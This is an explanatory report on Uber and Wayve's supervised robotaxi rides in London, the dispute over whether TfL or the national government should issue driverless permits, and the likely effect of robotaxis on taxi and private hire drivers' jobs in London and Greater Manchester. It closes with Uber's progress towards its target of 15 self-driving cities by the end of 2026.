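On 3 September 2026 Uber and Wayve began selling rides in London in cars driven by Wayve's software and supervised by a licensed driver. By mid-October no company had formally applied to run such a service without a driver, but an argument had grown over who should control robotaxis in the capital. The government issues APS permits, and TfL can only give or refuse its consent. A committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, wants TfL to issue the permits.

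### From a waiting list to paying passengers

The government had aimed for driverless pilots by spring 2026. In June, Uber was still collecting the names of Londoners who wanted to try a self-driving car. More than 100,000 people signed up in eight weeks, IoT Insider reported in early August. The companies planned to invite a small number of them before opening the service to everyone.

In the same month, Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, told the Assembly that no autonomous vehicle could currently meet TfL's private hire requirements, according to TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*. Yet by 5 August TfL had licensed Wayve's cars. Lord was probably referring to cars without drivers, because TfL did not approve Wayve's software as a substitute for a driver. It inspected the Ford Mustang Mach-Es against its ordinary standards and accepted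 Wayve's changes to them, including the cameras and radar.

The approval covers up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly. If the year began in August 2026, it will end at about the time the government plans to bring the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act into force.

Reports differ on how many cars were running at the launch. A New York Times article republished in The Irish Times gave 15, but *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) gave 12, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. Some reporters may have used the approved maximum instead. Either way, few people will get a ride. At 15 trips a day each, 15 cars would need more than 14 months to give everyone on the waiting list one trip.

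Passengers order an Uber in the usual way. If a Wayve car is available, the app offers it at about the price of an ordinary ride, and anyone who declines gets a car driven by a human. The Wayve cars can go anywhere in London but cannot yet make airport trips, according to CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026). At that price the service is unlikely to make money, since each car needs a driver as well as expensive equipment.

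### What people saw on the streets

Two days before the launch, a Wayve car took a New York Times reporter past Westminster Abbey and the Houses of Parliament. The driver's hands stayed in his lap as the car passed through pedestrian crossings and roadworks. *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May* (Popa, 2026) reports that Olivia Solon of Bloomberg, who rode on a wet morning that week, saw the driver's hands hovering over the wheel. The drivers may have had different habits, but a driver whose hands are in their lap needs slightly longer to take over.

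Neither account describes a serious mistake, though a few trips are too little evidence to judge the software by. People outside the cars noticed more problems. Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver, told the New York Times about a traffic jam near Tower Bridge in August, when two autonomous cars were stuck facing each other on a one-lane road until their safety drivers took over. The transport writer Christian Wolmar saw another test car stuck in a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, describes himself as a long-time sceptic, and Farrelly has a commercial interest in the subject. Neither says whose cars they were. But both describe hesitation, which witnesses also described to the Assembly committee and which would not be recorded in crash figures.

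The safety drivers resolved the Tower Bridge problem by taking the wheel. Without them, someone would have had to guide one of the cars remotely or travel to it. Such encounters could increase faster than the fleets, because doubling the number of cars roughly quadruples the number of pairs that can meet.

Explaining how hard Wayve's task had been, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times the roadworks. If that is even roughly right, it is a good reason not to assume that a safety record from San Francisco would hold in London.

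### Why Uber and Wayve chose private hire

Private hire licensing let the companies start quickly. It requires licences for the operator, the driver and the car, which Autonomous Vehicle International calls the "triple-lock". Uber already had an operator's licence and London has plenty of licensed drivers, so the companies mainly needed licensed cars. A driverless service would have needed national approval of the car and consent from TfL, which had not published guidance on how it would decide.

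The choice leaves the safety driver with the same legal duties as any other Uber driver. If the software drove through a red light, the driver would be legally responsible. That is a heavy burden for someone whose job is mostly to watch, and it gives drivers a strong reason to take over early when in doubt.

Uber's first invitations to its launch party described it as celebrating "autonomous rides in the city for the first time", according to Kersley. That description is defensible because the software does most of the driving, but legally a passenger is taking an ordinary private hire trip.

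Professor Siddartha Khastgir, who researches the safety of self-driving vehicles, welcomed the supervised trips and saw their immediate value in the safety evidence they could produce (University of Warwick, *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*). How much outsiders learn will depend on whether Uber and Wayve publish that evidence, especially records of when and why drivers took over.

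### Waymo, Baidu and Pony

Three other developers want to carry passengers in London, and none had reported doing so by late 2026.

| Company | Latest reported stage in London | Announced next step |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve, with Uber | Supervised paid rides | Driverless rides, no date given |
| Waymo | Supervised testing, no passengers | Passenger service, with TfL's consent |
| Baidu, with Freenow | Supervised testing in Brent | Public rides in 2027 |
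| Pony, with Uber | Plan announced, no road testing reported | Road testing |

Waymo was testing about 100 cars in London in July, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. That was far more than Wayve's service was allowed, but Waymo did not offer supervised rides to the public.

Baidu, where Pony's founders once worked, is testing its Apollo Go cars with Freenow, a taxi app owned by Lyft. The companies started in the London borough of Brent on 28 July. They expect to carry the public in 2027 but have not said whether those rides will be driverless, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

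Pony's plan is the least advanced, and its November results reported no road testing in London.

### Why nobody had applied for a driverless permit

By 15 October, neither Waymo, Uber and Wayve, nor Baidu and Freenow had formally applied to DVSA, according to *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026). This appears to be the latest clear public account, so an application could have followed in November.

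It is hard to reconcile with a July statement by techUK (2026), the technology industry's trade association, that London would have self-driving passenger services within the year, pending TfL's approval of "pilot applications now under consideration". The association may have meant informal proposals, or the private hire licences that TfL granted a few weeks later. Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, was vaguer in September. Asked about approval to remove the driver, he told the Associated Press that the process was "still playing out" (*Uber and Wayve debut robotaxi service in London*, 2026).

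Anonymous sources had told the Financial Times that TfL caused the delay by refusing to produce the guidelines that companies needed. Kersley found that the causes were more complicated and involved infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a Green Party power struggle at City Hall.

The missing guidance probably discouraged applications, because a company would not want to risk a refusal without knowing what TfL expected. But a company could legally have applied without it, and TfL would have had six weeks to answer once DVSA requested its consent. The companies may have had other reasons to wait, such as unfinished safety evidence.

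Keir Starmer's government keenly promoted robotaxis, but Wright reports that the team around his successor, Andy Burnham, seemed uneasy about the pace. Burnham had taken no public position on robotaxis by early September. Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, called the supervised launch "a large milestone". Analysts cited by the New York Times thought wider deployment might not come until 2027 or even 2028, and Kendall would not give a date.

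### The Assembly committee's inquiry

The London Assembly Transport Committee spent the summer investigating what TfL should consider before consenting to a driverless service. It heard from operators, taxi and private hire representatives, TfL, the Department for Transport, and people with experience of robotaxis in San Francisco and Oslo. It called two TfL directors, Christina Calderato and Danny Price, to a public hearing on 14 July (London Assembly, 2026).

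It also commissioned a poll from YouGov, which surveyed 1,053 Londoners in June and found 42% opposed to introducing the cars and 29% in favour. Caroline Russell, who chairs the committee, called the strength of opposition "concerning" in a statement from the London Assembly (2026). The poll predates the launch, so hardly any respondents could have ridden in such a car in London, and opinion may shift as people see more of them.

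The committee published its report on 12 October. Its main conclusion was that it had not yet heard enough evidence to be persuaded that London should welcome autonomous passenger services.

Operators had made strong safety claims based on American studies. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, disputed them, and the committee doubted that the results would apply to London. Wolmar goes further, calling the safety claims of Waymo and others "flimsy in the extreme". That is too harsh on Waymo, given the American insurance institute's study of its crashes. The committee's narrower doubt is better founded, and the institute's researchers shared it.

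Wolmar's stronger point is that Waymo compares its cars with human-driven vehicles, but buses and the Tube are safer forms of transport. A robotaxi could therefore be safer than an ordinary car and still increase the risk to someone who would otherwise take a bus or the Tube.

**Congestion.** Russell warned that the cars could delay buses or block a busy junction. They could do this by hesitating, as Tumlin described in San Francisco, or by adding traffic. Better software may fix the hesitation, but extra traffic is harder to fix, and the committee wants operators to monitor how far their cars drive empty.

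Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy at TfL, suggested following Oslo, where autonomous vehicles serve areas with little public transport and take people to stations. CILT(UK), the professional body for transport and logistics, reported his evidence that the vehicles could support the mayor's transport strategy if the right rules came in time. On 3 December the London Assembly asked the mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport, according to its *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026).

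The cars on trial cannot take a passenger who stays in a wheelchair. Many ordinary Ubers can't either, but their drivers can fold a wheelchair into the boot or guide a blind passenger to the door. A driverless service would remove that help. The supervised trips do not test how passengers would manage without it, because every car still has someone who can get out and help.

The committee heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion by someone else. A driver might notice that a passenger had collapsed and head for a hospital, or refuse to leave with someone who was clearly frightened. But a driverless car removes the risk of assault by the driver. The companies would need to show that remote staff could notice trouble and respond quickly without watching passengers constantly.

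Witnesses described poor coordination between robotaxis and emergency crews. Wolmar writes that an incident with ambulances has already happened in London, but gives no details. The committee recommended that operators, the police and other emergency services work more closely together, and that data be shared widely.

The committee also examined what robotaxis could do to drivers' livelihoods, and asked for a fair transition for them.

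### Who should issue the permits

The London Assembly's *DfT v TfL* (2026), the press release for the report, presented the issue as a contest between the Department for Transport and TfL. The committee accepts that the present scheme is an interim one for small trials. It wants TfL to issue and withdraw APS permits and to cap the number of cars once the Automated Vehicles Act takes full effect.

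The government does not seem to have answered the report publicly, but it had already defended national permits. In a letter to the committee's chair, the Department for Transport (2026) argued that having DVSA issue the permits gives operators a consistent approach across the country, while TfL and the boroughs consider local effects. The department relied on a review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on reforming the law. They found that existing licences suit driverless cars badly. For example, a car-club member drives the hired car, while a private hire customer gets a driver, but that difference disappears when the car can drive itself. The Commissions also favoured a national system because licensing such cars requires specialist knowledge of self-driving safety.

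Businesses also want predictability. BusinessLDN (2026), which represents London companies, told the committee that a clear and proportionate route to market would make the city more competitive internationally. A developer planning services in several cities would rather learn one set of rules than a different set for each city.

One argument for local control is that TfL runs the buses and manages the main roads, so it would have to deal with any congestion that robotaxis cause. Yet Calderato told the committee that TfL could not attach conditions to a permit, and that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". Operators might accept limits in return for consent, but it is unclear how TfL would enforce them. TfL currently has more continuing control over Wayve's 15 cars, which have drivers, than it would have over a much larger driverless fleet.

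TfL has slightly more power than Calderato describes. It can already stop a fleet from growing, because extra cars need fresh consent. But it cannot shrink a fleet or shut down a service that is going badly, so the power to withdraw permits would probably change more than the power to set a cap.

Sadiq Khan, the mayor, supports much of the committee's case. EconoTimes, relaying a Guardian report of 1 November, wrote that Khan was lobbying for TfL to have more powers over automated vehicles. He raised the possibility of a cap because of the effects on congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods, but the report gave no number or timetable.

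The operators do not appear to have replied to the report directly either. Waymo wrote in its *Vision for London*, published in September, that it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent". The wording is conciliatory but commits Waymo to nothing beyond what the law already requires. Maredia told the New York Times that public acceptance would depend on proving the service safe and reliable.

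Both sides have a good argument, largely because they are arguing about different decisions. Whether software can drive safely is a technical question, and it would be wasteful for every city to investigate it separately. But how many cars should wait outside a station, or drive empty past a school, depends on the place. The committee's proposal would not by itself end national approval of the vehicles, so national officials could go on testing the software while TfL decided who could run a service and how large it could be.

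Under a cap, TfL would have to divide a limited number of places between companies, and those that got places could charge more. TfL has also historically had no power to cap ordinary private hire cars, which take up just as much road. A cap on robotaxis alone would be easier to justify if the pilots showed that robotaxis drive more empty miles or block more streets than cars with human drivers.

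### What London tells Manchester

London shows that Pony, Verne and Uber would not need an APS permit to start charging passengers in Manchester. Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers there about a month after getting private hire licences. But Wayve is a London company that already knew the city's streets, and Uber had an established operation there, while Pony's cars had only just begun testing in Manchester in October.

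A council in Greater Manchester might copy TfL's approach and license a small number of modified cars for a limited time. It would have less control than TfL in practice, because if it refused, the companies could get licences from another council and still work in its area. They would have a political reason not to, since they would later need the first council's consent.

The argument for local permits is also weaker in Greater Manchester. Letting each of its ten councils issue permits would create the patchwork that the government wants to avoid, unless the combined authority took over licensing first. Burnham might be open to that, as a former mayor of Greater Manchester who has long favoured moving power out of Whitehall.

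Paid rides with safety drivers in Manchester would not be a sign that driverless rides are close. Six weeks after the London launch, Uber and Wayve had not applied for the permit they would need to remove the safety driver. An application to DVSA, or the listing of Pony's car as able to drive itself, would be a much better sign.

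## Drivers' jobs and the unions' objections

Someone with a licence still has to sit behind the wheel whenever a supervised robotaxi is working, so the threat to drivers' jobs begins when companies remove that person. Unions want protection before then, and one has asked Andy Burnham, now prime minister, to halt the trials. The unions' figures cover everyone whose work could eventually be at risk. A first driverless fleet in Greater Manchester would affect far fewer people, since 100 cars might do the work of about 200 full-time drivers.

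### How many drivers there are

England had 417,300 taxi and private hire driver licences on 1 April 2026, according to the latest official statistics, reported in TaxiPoint's *THE TRADE IS RETIRING*. That was 9% more than in 2024. The growth came from private hire-only licences, which rose by 13% to 296,800, while taxi-only licences fell by 11% to about 30,400. Another 84,700 licences cover both.

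The number of people is somewhat lower, because a driver with licences from two councils counts twice. The Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, background quality report* (2026) also explains that the figures include drivers who use apps but can't separate them from the rest. The figures therefore don't show how many people drive for Uber.

Greater Manchester's ten councils license about 15,000 to 17,000 drivers. The lower figure comes from a survey for Arup and AECOM's *Greater Manchester Taxi Review* (2025), in which 4,202 replies represented about 28% of local licence holders. The higher figure is an estimate from the official count of April 2024, which the trade paper Private Hire and Taxi Monthly reproduces in *Number of Taxi & Private Hire Drivers and Operators*. The City of Manchester had 5,740 driver licences, Bolton 1,808, Trafford 1,372, Wigan 1,269,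 Salford 1,213, Stockport 1,107, Tameside 912 and Bury 905, for a total of 14,326. If Oldham and Rochdale each had about as many as the average of the other seven councils outside the city, the total for all ten would be roughly 16,800.

Local licence figures leave out a large part of the workforce. *GM Taxi Review* (Burnham and Todd, 2025), a report to the combined authority while Burnham was mayor, estimated that other councils had licensed 49% of the private hire cars working in the region. There were more than 12,000 of these cars, up from just under 7,000 in 2023, and their licence holders live in Greater Manchester. Many get their licences from Wolverhampton, which had 42,843 driver licences in 2024, more than seven times as many as Manchester, according to PHTM. Assuming one driver for each car licensed elsewhere, about 27,000 to 29,000 people drive taxis or private hire cars in Greater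 Manchester.

### Employment and pay

The government estimated in 2025 that 84% of taxi and private hire drivers were self-employed. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", a status between self-employed and employee. This entitles them to the minimum wage and holiday pay, but not to redundancy pay, which only employees can claim. Drivers who lose work to robotaxis will therefore probably get fewer bookings and wait longer between them, rather than be formally dismissed.

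Drivers' earnings are harder to establish than their numbers. The department used to publish a profile of drivers based on a household survey, but suspended it in 2026 because the survey included too few drivers for reliable estimates. In 2025, University of Oxford researchers published more detailed evidence on Uber, based on about 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. They found that after Uber changed how it set fares and pay in 2023, the drivers' average earnings fell from more than £22 an hour to just over £19, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and Uber disputed the findings.

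The growing number of drivers licensed elsewhere has already pushed down fares in Greater Manchester and made it harder for locally licensed drivers to earn a living, according to Arup and AECOM. Officials also worried that drivers who were older, on low incomes or from ethnic minorities would struggle to pay for cleaner cars. In June 2025 about 1,300 of the locally licensed private hire cars, or 10%, did not meet the region's emission standards.

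Retirement could absorb part of a slow decline in driving work. The average driver in England was 48 in 2024, and 18% were 60 or over. But a robotaxi on Uber's app would compete most directly with private hire drivers, who are less likely to be near retirement than taxi drivers. In London, about 20% of private hire drivers were 56 or older in January 2026, compared with 59% of taxi drivers.

### What the unions want

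The GMB, a large general union, has represented Uber's drivers in talks with the company since 2021. At its conference in Blackpool on 8 June 2026, delegates heard that robotaxis put more than 300,000 private hire drivers' jobs at risk, according to Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026). The figure is close to the number of private hire licences in England. It is a count of the drivers exposed to the technology, not a forecast of how many will lose their work or when.

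The delegates voted to seek a law protecting drivers from lost jobs and lower earnings. They also voted to seek a "just transition" fund for drivers whose work the cars replace, paid for by a levy on the companies that operate the cars. Ali Haydor, a private hire driver and delegate, accepted that technology would keep developing but objected to workers carrying all the risk while companies took the rewards.

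The fund would need a way to decide who qualifies. A factory can list the people it has made redundant, but a private hire driver whose bookings fall by a fifth might have lost them to robotaxis, new drivers or a better bus service. Paying every licensed driver in the affected area would avoid that problem but leave less for each driver.

The GMB also wants a legal right to consultation when employers plan to automate tasks. That right could exclude most drivers unless the law covered self-employed people and workers as well as employees.

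The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a smaller union, went further on 15 July. It demanded that Burnham, who was about to become prime minister, pause the deployment of robotaxis in London as one of his first acts in office. Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials* reports that the union warned of more congestion, risks to public safety and the loss of tens of thousands of jobs. Cristina-Georgiana Ioanitescu, the union's general secretary, said Londoners should not be "guinea pigs for unproven technology". The demand came three months before the Manchester test and mentioned Manchester only as the place where Burnham had been mayor.

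Ioanitescu also wanted no commercial service to begin without independent evidence that the cars were "demonstrably safer than a professional human driver". That is a much harder standard than being safer than the average motorist. Even Waymo lacks the data to compare its cars with professional drivers. If applied strictly, the condition would rule out driverless services in Britain for years.

### Burnham and Manchester

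As mayor, Burnham wrote in a November 2025 report with Sara Todd, Trafford Council's chief executive, that driverless taxis were "on the horizon" and raised "pressing social and economic questions", including how to support affected workers. They did not propose an answer. Burnham had also backed a campaign for local licensing, which would protect Greater Manchester's drivers from competitors licensed elsewhere. This suggests some sympathy for drivers, but it doesn't show that he would stop robotaxis.

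The trials went ahead despite the union's demand. Seven weeks after it, Uber and Wayve began charging passengers in London, and Burnham had still taken no public position. Supervised tests don't need a permit, so he had none to cancel, but ministers could still block driverless rides by refusing to list the cars.

Drivers' groups and councils in Greater Manchester do not seem to have responded publicly to the October test. In 2025 the region's leaders were asked to approve a taxi industry working group under the transport commissioner, with two trade representatives from each council area. Its purpose is to bring taxis into line with the Bee Network, so robotaxis would be an obvious subject for it to discuss.

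### The London Assembly's evidence

Private hire drivers told the London Assembly Transport Committee that they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". The committee discussed job losses separately from its criteria for TfL's consent to driverless services, and urged TfL to seek a fair transition and funding for the trade. The ADCU had asked the committee for a transition that drivers could enforce in law.

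This evidence shows that drivers are afraid, but it can't show how many jobs will be lost. The fear matters because drivers may leave the trade, or put off replacing a car, long before a robotaxi takes a booking from them. So far, London's drivers aren't leaving. The city had 104,776 licensed private hire drivers in January 2026 and 111,263 by 26 July, according to TaxiPoint's *HUGE RISE* (2026). In the last week of that period, TfL granted 701 new licences, compared with the 15 cars it has allowed Wayve.

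### What the government and Uber say

Ministers have often said that self-driving vehicles could create 38,000 jobs and an industry worth £42 billion in Britain by 2035. The forecast starts from expected sales of self-driving vehicles of all kinds, including private cars, and assumes that British companies win a share of the business. The jobs are mainly in making vehicles and their technology. The forecast is of little use for judging the effect on drivers, because it doesn't subtract the driving work that the vehicles would replace. Drivers who lose work may also lack the skills for the new jobs or live far from them.

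When the government designed the permit scheme, it expected drivers to face more competition, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Automated Passenger Services (APS) permitting* (2025). The committee, an independent body that checks the evidence behind new regulations, found the government's assessment fit for purpose. But it said officials could have indicated how large the costs would be for small businesses already in the trade, most of which are self-employed drivers.

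The assessment's conclusion that the scheme would benefit the country is also weaker than it sounds. The effects that officials could put in money terms came to a net cost of £2.1 million. They expected this to be outweighed by gains they had not valued, such as better services for passengers and higher profits for operators. Those gains may well be real, but officials valued neither the passengers' gains nor the drivers' losses, so the assessment can't show which is larger.

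Uber responds that people and robotaxis will share its network for many years. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in 2025 that he expected Uber to have more human drivers and couriers over the next five to seven years because the business was growing. But he said replacing them would become a real issue in 10 to 15 years. The company also points to new work in charging, cleaning and supervising the cars.

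The first part of that answer is plausible, because Uber would still need drivers for the busiest hours and for trips the cars can't make. But the quiet, predictable trips that suit robotaxis also help drivers fill the hours between peaks, so a driver who stays on the network could still earn less.

Uber does not always oppose the unions. In *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, Sellers (2026) reported in September that Uber had sided with a union to slow the spread of driverless cars, and saw Waymo as the real target. Uber has good reason to fear a rival that can carry passengers without Uber's drivers or app. Its support for drivers may therefore last only until it has enough robotaxis of its own.

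### Would lower fares create more work?

Another reply is that robotaxis will make rides cheaper, so people will take more of them. This is sound, but the extra trips help drivers only if drivers get some of them. If robotaxis serve all the new demand and drivers have to cut prices to compete, the market can grow while drivers' incomes fall. Something similar has already happened in Greater Manchester, where extra private hire cars brought fares down at local drivers' expense.

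The effect has not begun in Britain either, since Uber's London robotaxis are no cheaper than its ordinary rides, according to Eastern Eye's *Uber Robotaxis Cost the Same as Normal London Rides* (2026). Whether fares fall later will depend on how much it costs per mile to run a robotaxi.

### Cities where robotaxis already compete

Driverless cars won passengers quickly in San Francisco. YipitData, a market research company, estimated that in November 2024 Waymo had 22% of the ride-hailing business in the area its cars covered, up from almost nothing 15 months earlier. Lyft also had 22%, while Uber still had 55%.

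Waymo's 22% market share alone doesn't show how many trips human drivers lost. They had the other 78%, so they would have kept as much business as before only if the whole market had grown by about 28%, and the estimate doesn't show whether it did. It also covers companies rather than drivers, so it can't show how hourly pay changed.

Waymo won those passengers despite charging more than Uber and Lyft. In the spring of 2025 Obi, a price comparison company, found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Passengers evidently valued something other than price, perhaps privacy or a smoother ride. The higher fares weaken the argument that robotaxis create work by lowering fares, although Waymo's prices may have changed since.

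In Austin, Waymo's cars take bookings through Uber's app, as Pony's would in Manchester. Khosrowshahi told investors in May 2025 that about 100 Waymo cars there were completing more trips a day than 99% of the city's drivers. The figure comes from Uber and doesn't measure drivers' earnings. But on a shared network Uber's software assigns each booking to a driver or a robotaxi, and in Austin it was keeping the robotaxis very busy.

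Phoenix has had public driverless rides since 2020, but comparing drivers' pay there before and after Waymo's arrival would not isolate the effect of the driverless cars. The pandemic, the number of people driving and changes to Uber's pay system have also affected earnings. A better study would follow drivers in the areas Waymo entered and in similar areas it did not, using records of their hours, costs and earnings from before the cars arrived.

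Wuhan, in central China, is the clearest example of drivers facing cheaper robotaxis. In 2024 Baidu had several hundred cars there, with reported fares of 4 to 16 yuan for trips that cost 18 to 28 yuan with a driver. A local taxi company asked the city to limit robotaxis, complaining that falling income had forced some of its taxis off the road. The company had an obvious interest in a limit. Drivers also faced more competition from one another, as the number of licensed ride-hailing drivers in China had risen from about 4.4 million to 7 million in two years.

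Uber's arrival in American cities provides better statistical evidence, though about a different technology. The economists Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey compared cities that Uber entered at different times. They found that the number of people employed as taxi drivers did not fall, but their earnings dropped by about 10% relative to cities without Uber. The drop in earnings is a reason for concern in Manchester. The finding on jobs offers limited reassurance, because Uber brought in more human drivers and a driverless fleet would not.

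### How many drivers 100 cars could replace

Suppose Greater Manchester has 100 driverless cars. On a typical day, 90 are in service, and each works 16 hours and spends the rest of the day charging or being cleaned, for a total of 10,080 working hours a week. If the cars complete as many trips an hour as human drivers, and nobody would otherwise have taken 20% of those trips by taxi, they replace 8,064 hours of human driving a week. At 40 hours a week each, that is the work of about 202 drivers.

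The result depends heavily on assumptions that no company has tested in Manchester, so the table also gives a low and a high case.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in service each day | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Hours each car works a day | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Trips that are new to taxis | 50% | 20% | None |
| Drivers' hours replaced a week | 3,360 | 8,064 | 13,300 |
| Full-time drivers replaced | 84 | 202 | 333 |

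Even the low case may overstate how many drivers the cars would replace at first. At two trips an hour, a car in the middle case would make 32 trips a day. The Zagreb service averaged fewer than 60 trips a day in total, or under six per car if Verne still had the ten cars it was running in May. At that rate, a hundred cars would replace only about 50 drivers.

However, far more than 202 people would lose some income. If the loss in the middle case were spread evenly over 27,000 drivers, each would lose about 18 minutes of work a week, which few would notice. But a pilot in the city centre or on the airport route would concentrate the loss on the drivers who depend on those trips.

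The same fleet would create some jobs. If one remote assistant can watch ten cars, and each car needs an hour of cleaning and charging work a day, 90 cars would need about 41 full-time staff, or one for every five drivers replaced, plus a few managers and engineers. The remote assistants could work outside Manchester, and drivers who choose their own hours may not want depot shifts.

At 50p a ride, the GMB's levy would raise about £524,000 a year from the example fleet, or roughly £2,600 for each full-time driver replaced. That might cover a training course, but it would not replace a lost income for long.

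For now, drivers face much more competition from other drivers than from robotaxis. The number of private hire cars working in Greater Manchester but licensed elsewhere has grown by more than 5,000 since 2023, about 25 times the number of drivers that the 100 robotaxis would replace. Across England outside London, the number of private hire cars rose 20% in two years to about 196,600, TaxiPoint reports.

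The job losses in the unions' largest warnings would require much bigger fleets than anyone has announced for Britain. If each driverless car replaced about two drivers, replacing 20,000 drivers would take roughly 10,000 cars, five times as many as Pony and Uber plan for their first five European cities combined. Companies would need years to build and license that many, so the government has time to set up a transition fund before most of the losses occur.

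## Uber's target of 15 cities by the end of 2026

Uber aims to have self-driving cars on its app in 15 cities by the end of 2026. At the start of December, it appeared to be live in nine. It will probably miss the target, because its partners now expect to launch in two of the remaining six cities in 2027. Manchester is not one of the 15, and the current test there would not count anyway because the public cannot ride.

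### From ten cities to fifteen

The target was lower at first. In November 2025 Uber expected to be "live with autonomous vehicle deployments" in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, according to prepared remarks quoted by TipRanks, an investment news site. Uber had already launched in Abu Dhabi, Atlanta, Austin and Riyadh. It named seven more places, including London, Munich and the San Francisco Bay Area, that it expected to reach in 2026 or 2027.

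By April 2026 the target had risen to at least 15 cities, about half of them in the United States, according to S&P Global (2026), a financial data company. Uber probably raised it in February, when it published its annual results.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, repeated the target on 5 August, telling investors that the company was live in seven cities and on track for 15 by the end of the year (*Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). *Uber Q2*, by the Indian news agency ANI (2026), lists all 15 cities from Uber's presentation.

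ANI did not identify which seven cities were live, but they are almost certainly the first seven on its list: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Dallas, Austin, Atlanta, Riyadh and Las Vegas. The other eight include the Bay Area, Tokyo, London and Zagreb, where Khosrowshahi said launches were still to come. He also said Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was coming to Las Vegas, so Uber was probably already working there with another developer, most likely Motional, whose cars Uber had offered in the city before.

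### Nine cities live, six to go

The table shows when rides began through Uber's app, which in Zagreb was after the service itself launched. For services that began with safety drivers and may have changed since, the last column gives the status at launch.

| City | Partner | Start on Uber's app | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide | December 2024 | Driverless since November 2025 |
| Austin | Waymo | March 2025 | Driverless |
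| Atlanta | Waymo | June 2025 | Driverless |
| Riyadh | WeRide | October 2025 | Supervised at launch |
| Dallas | Avride | December 2025 | Supervised at launch |
| Dubai | WeRide | December 2025 | Supervised at launch |
| Las Vegas | Probably Motional | By August 2026 | Unclear |
| Zagreb | Pony and Verne | August 2026 | Supervised |
| London | Wayve | September 2026 | Supervised |
| Tokyo | Wayve and Nissan | Planned for late 2026 | None reported |
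| Los Angeles | Volkswagen | None reported | None reported |
| Zurich | Unclear | None reported | None reported |
| Madrid | Unclear | None reported | None reported |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Nuro and Lucid | Planned for early 2027 | Driverless tests, no public rides |
| Munich | Momenta, Autobrains | Possibly early 2027 | Supervised at first |

The count of nine includes the seven cities that were live in August, assuming none has closed since. Uber does not appear to have published a new count for December.

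The clearest delay is in the Bay Area. Nuro, which develops driving software, and the electric carmaker Lucid tested there with safety drivers for almost a year before starting tests without them in Palo Alto and three neighbouring cities in late November. Rides for employees and production of the cars come next, and the public launch has moved from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026).

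Munich may open at about the same time. The German news item *Bericht* (2026) reported in August that, according to Igal Raichelgauz, founder of the Israeli developer Autobrains, the first rides there could begin early in 2027, initially with a safety driver. Uber originally announced Momenta as its developer in Munich, so it may now have two there.

That leaves Tokyo, Los Angeles, Zurich and Madrid. If all four opened in December, Uber would reach 13 cities. To reach 15, it would also need two cities that were not on the August list, or earlier starts in the Bay Area and Munich than its partners expect. Houston is unlikely to be one of the extra two. S&P Global included it among the plans for 2026, but *Uber, Nuro And Lucid To Launch Robotaxi Service In Houston By 2027* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported in June that it would be the second city for the Nuro and Lucid cars, after the Bay Area. Hong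 Kong, which S&P Global also mentioned, is a possible late addition.

Uber could also add a city without a new launch by counting Arlington separately from Dallas, which is about 20 miles away. It named the two separately in November 2025, but by August only Dallas was on the list.

### What counts as a launch

Uber counts supervised services towards its target. Khosrowshahi said in August that the most important milestones were launches and the number of live cities, "both with vehicle operators and then without vehicle operators". "Vehicle operator" is Uber's term for a safety driver. London, with at most 15 supervised cars, therefore counts as one city, as does Austin, where Waymo's cars run without safety drivers.

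Uber apparently counts a city as live once its customers can book a self-driving car there in the Uber app, so testing alone does not seem to count. Nuro and Lucid's cars were already on Bay Area roads with safety drivers in August, yet Khosrowshahi described the launch there as still to come. He said the same of Zagreb, although Verne had been selling rides there through its own app since April.

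Manchester doesn't meet that condition. Its absence from the list is weaker evidence, because Uber and Pony announced the test two months after the list came out. If the companies started supervised paid rides in Manchester before the end of December, it would probably count as an extra city outside the list, but they haven't announced a start date.

### How many cars

Along with the city target, Khosrowshahi told investors in November that he expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber's platform by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 "by 2027", according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026), a French report on the results. He almost certainly meant the end of 2027, since the fleet could not nearly triple between the end of 2026 and the start of 2027.

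The 700 figure is a forecast, so the number on the road in November was probably lower. *Uber Earnings* (Szumski, 2026), an analysis for the investment research company Morningstar, also gives 700. The 2,000 figure comes from ABC Bourse's translated quotation. *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (secwatch.observer, 2026), an automated summary of Uber's filing, covers the financial results but includes neither fleet figure.

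"Fully autonomous" is also ambiguous. If it means driverless, the cars in London and Zagreb don't count towards the 700. If it means equipped with a Level 4 system, they could count even with safety drivers aboard.

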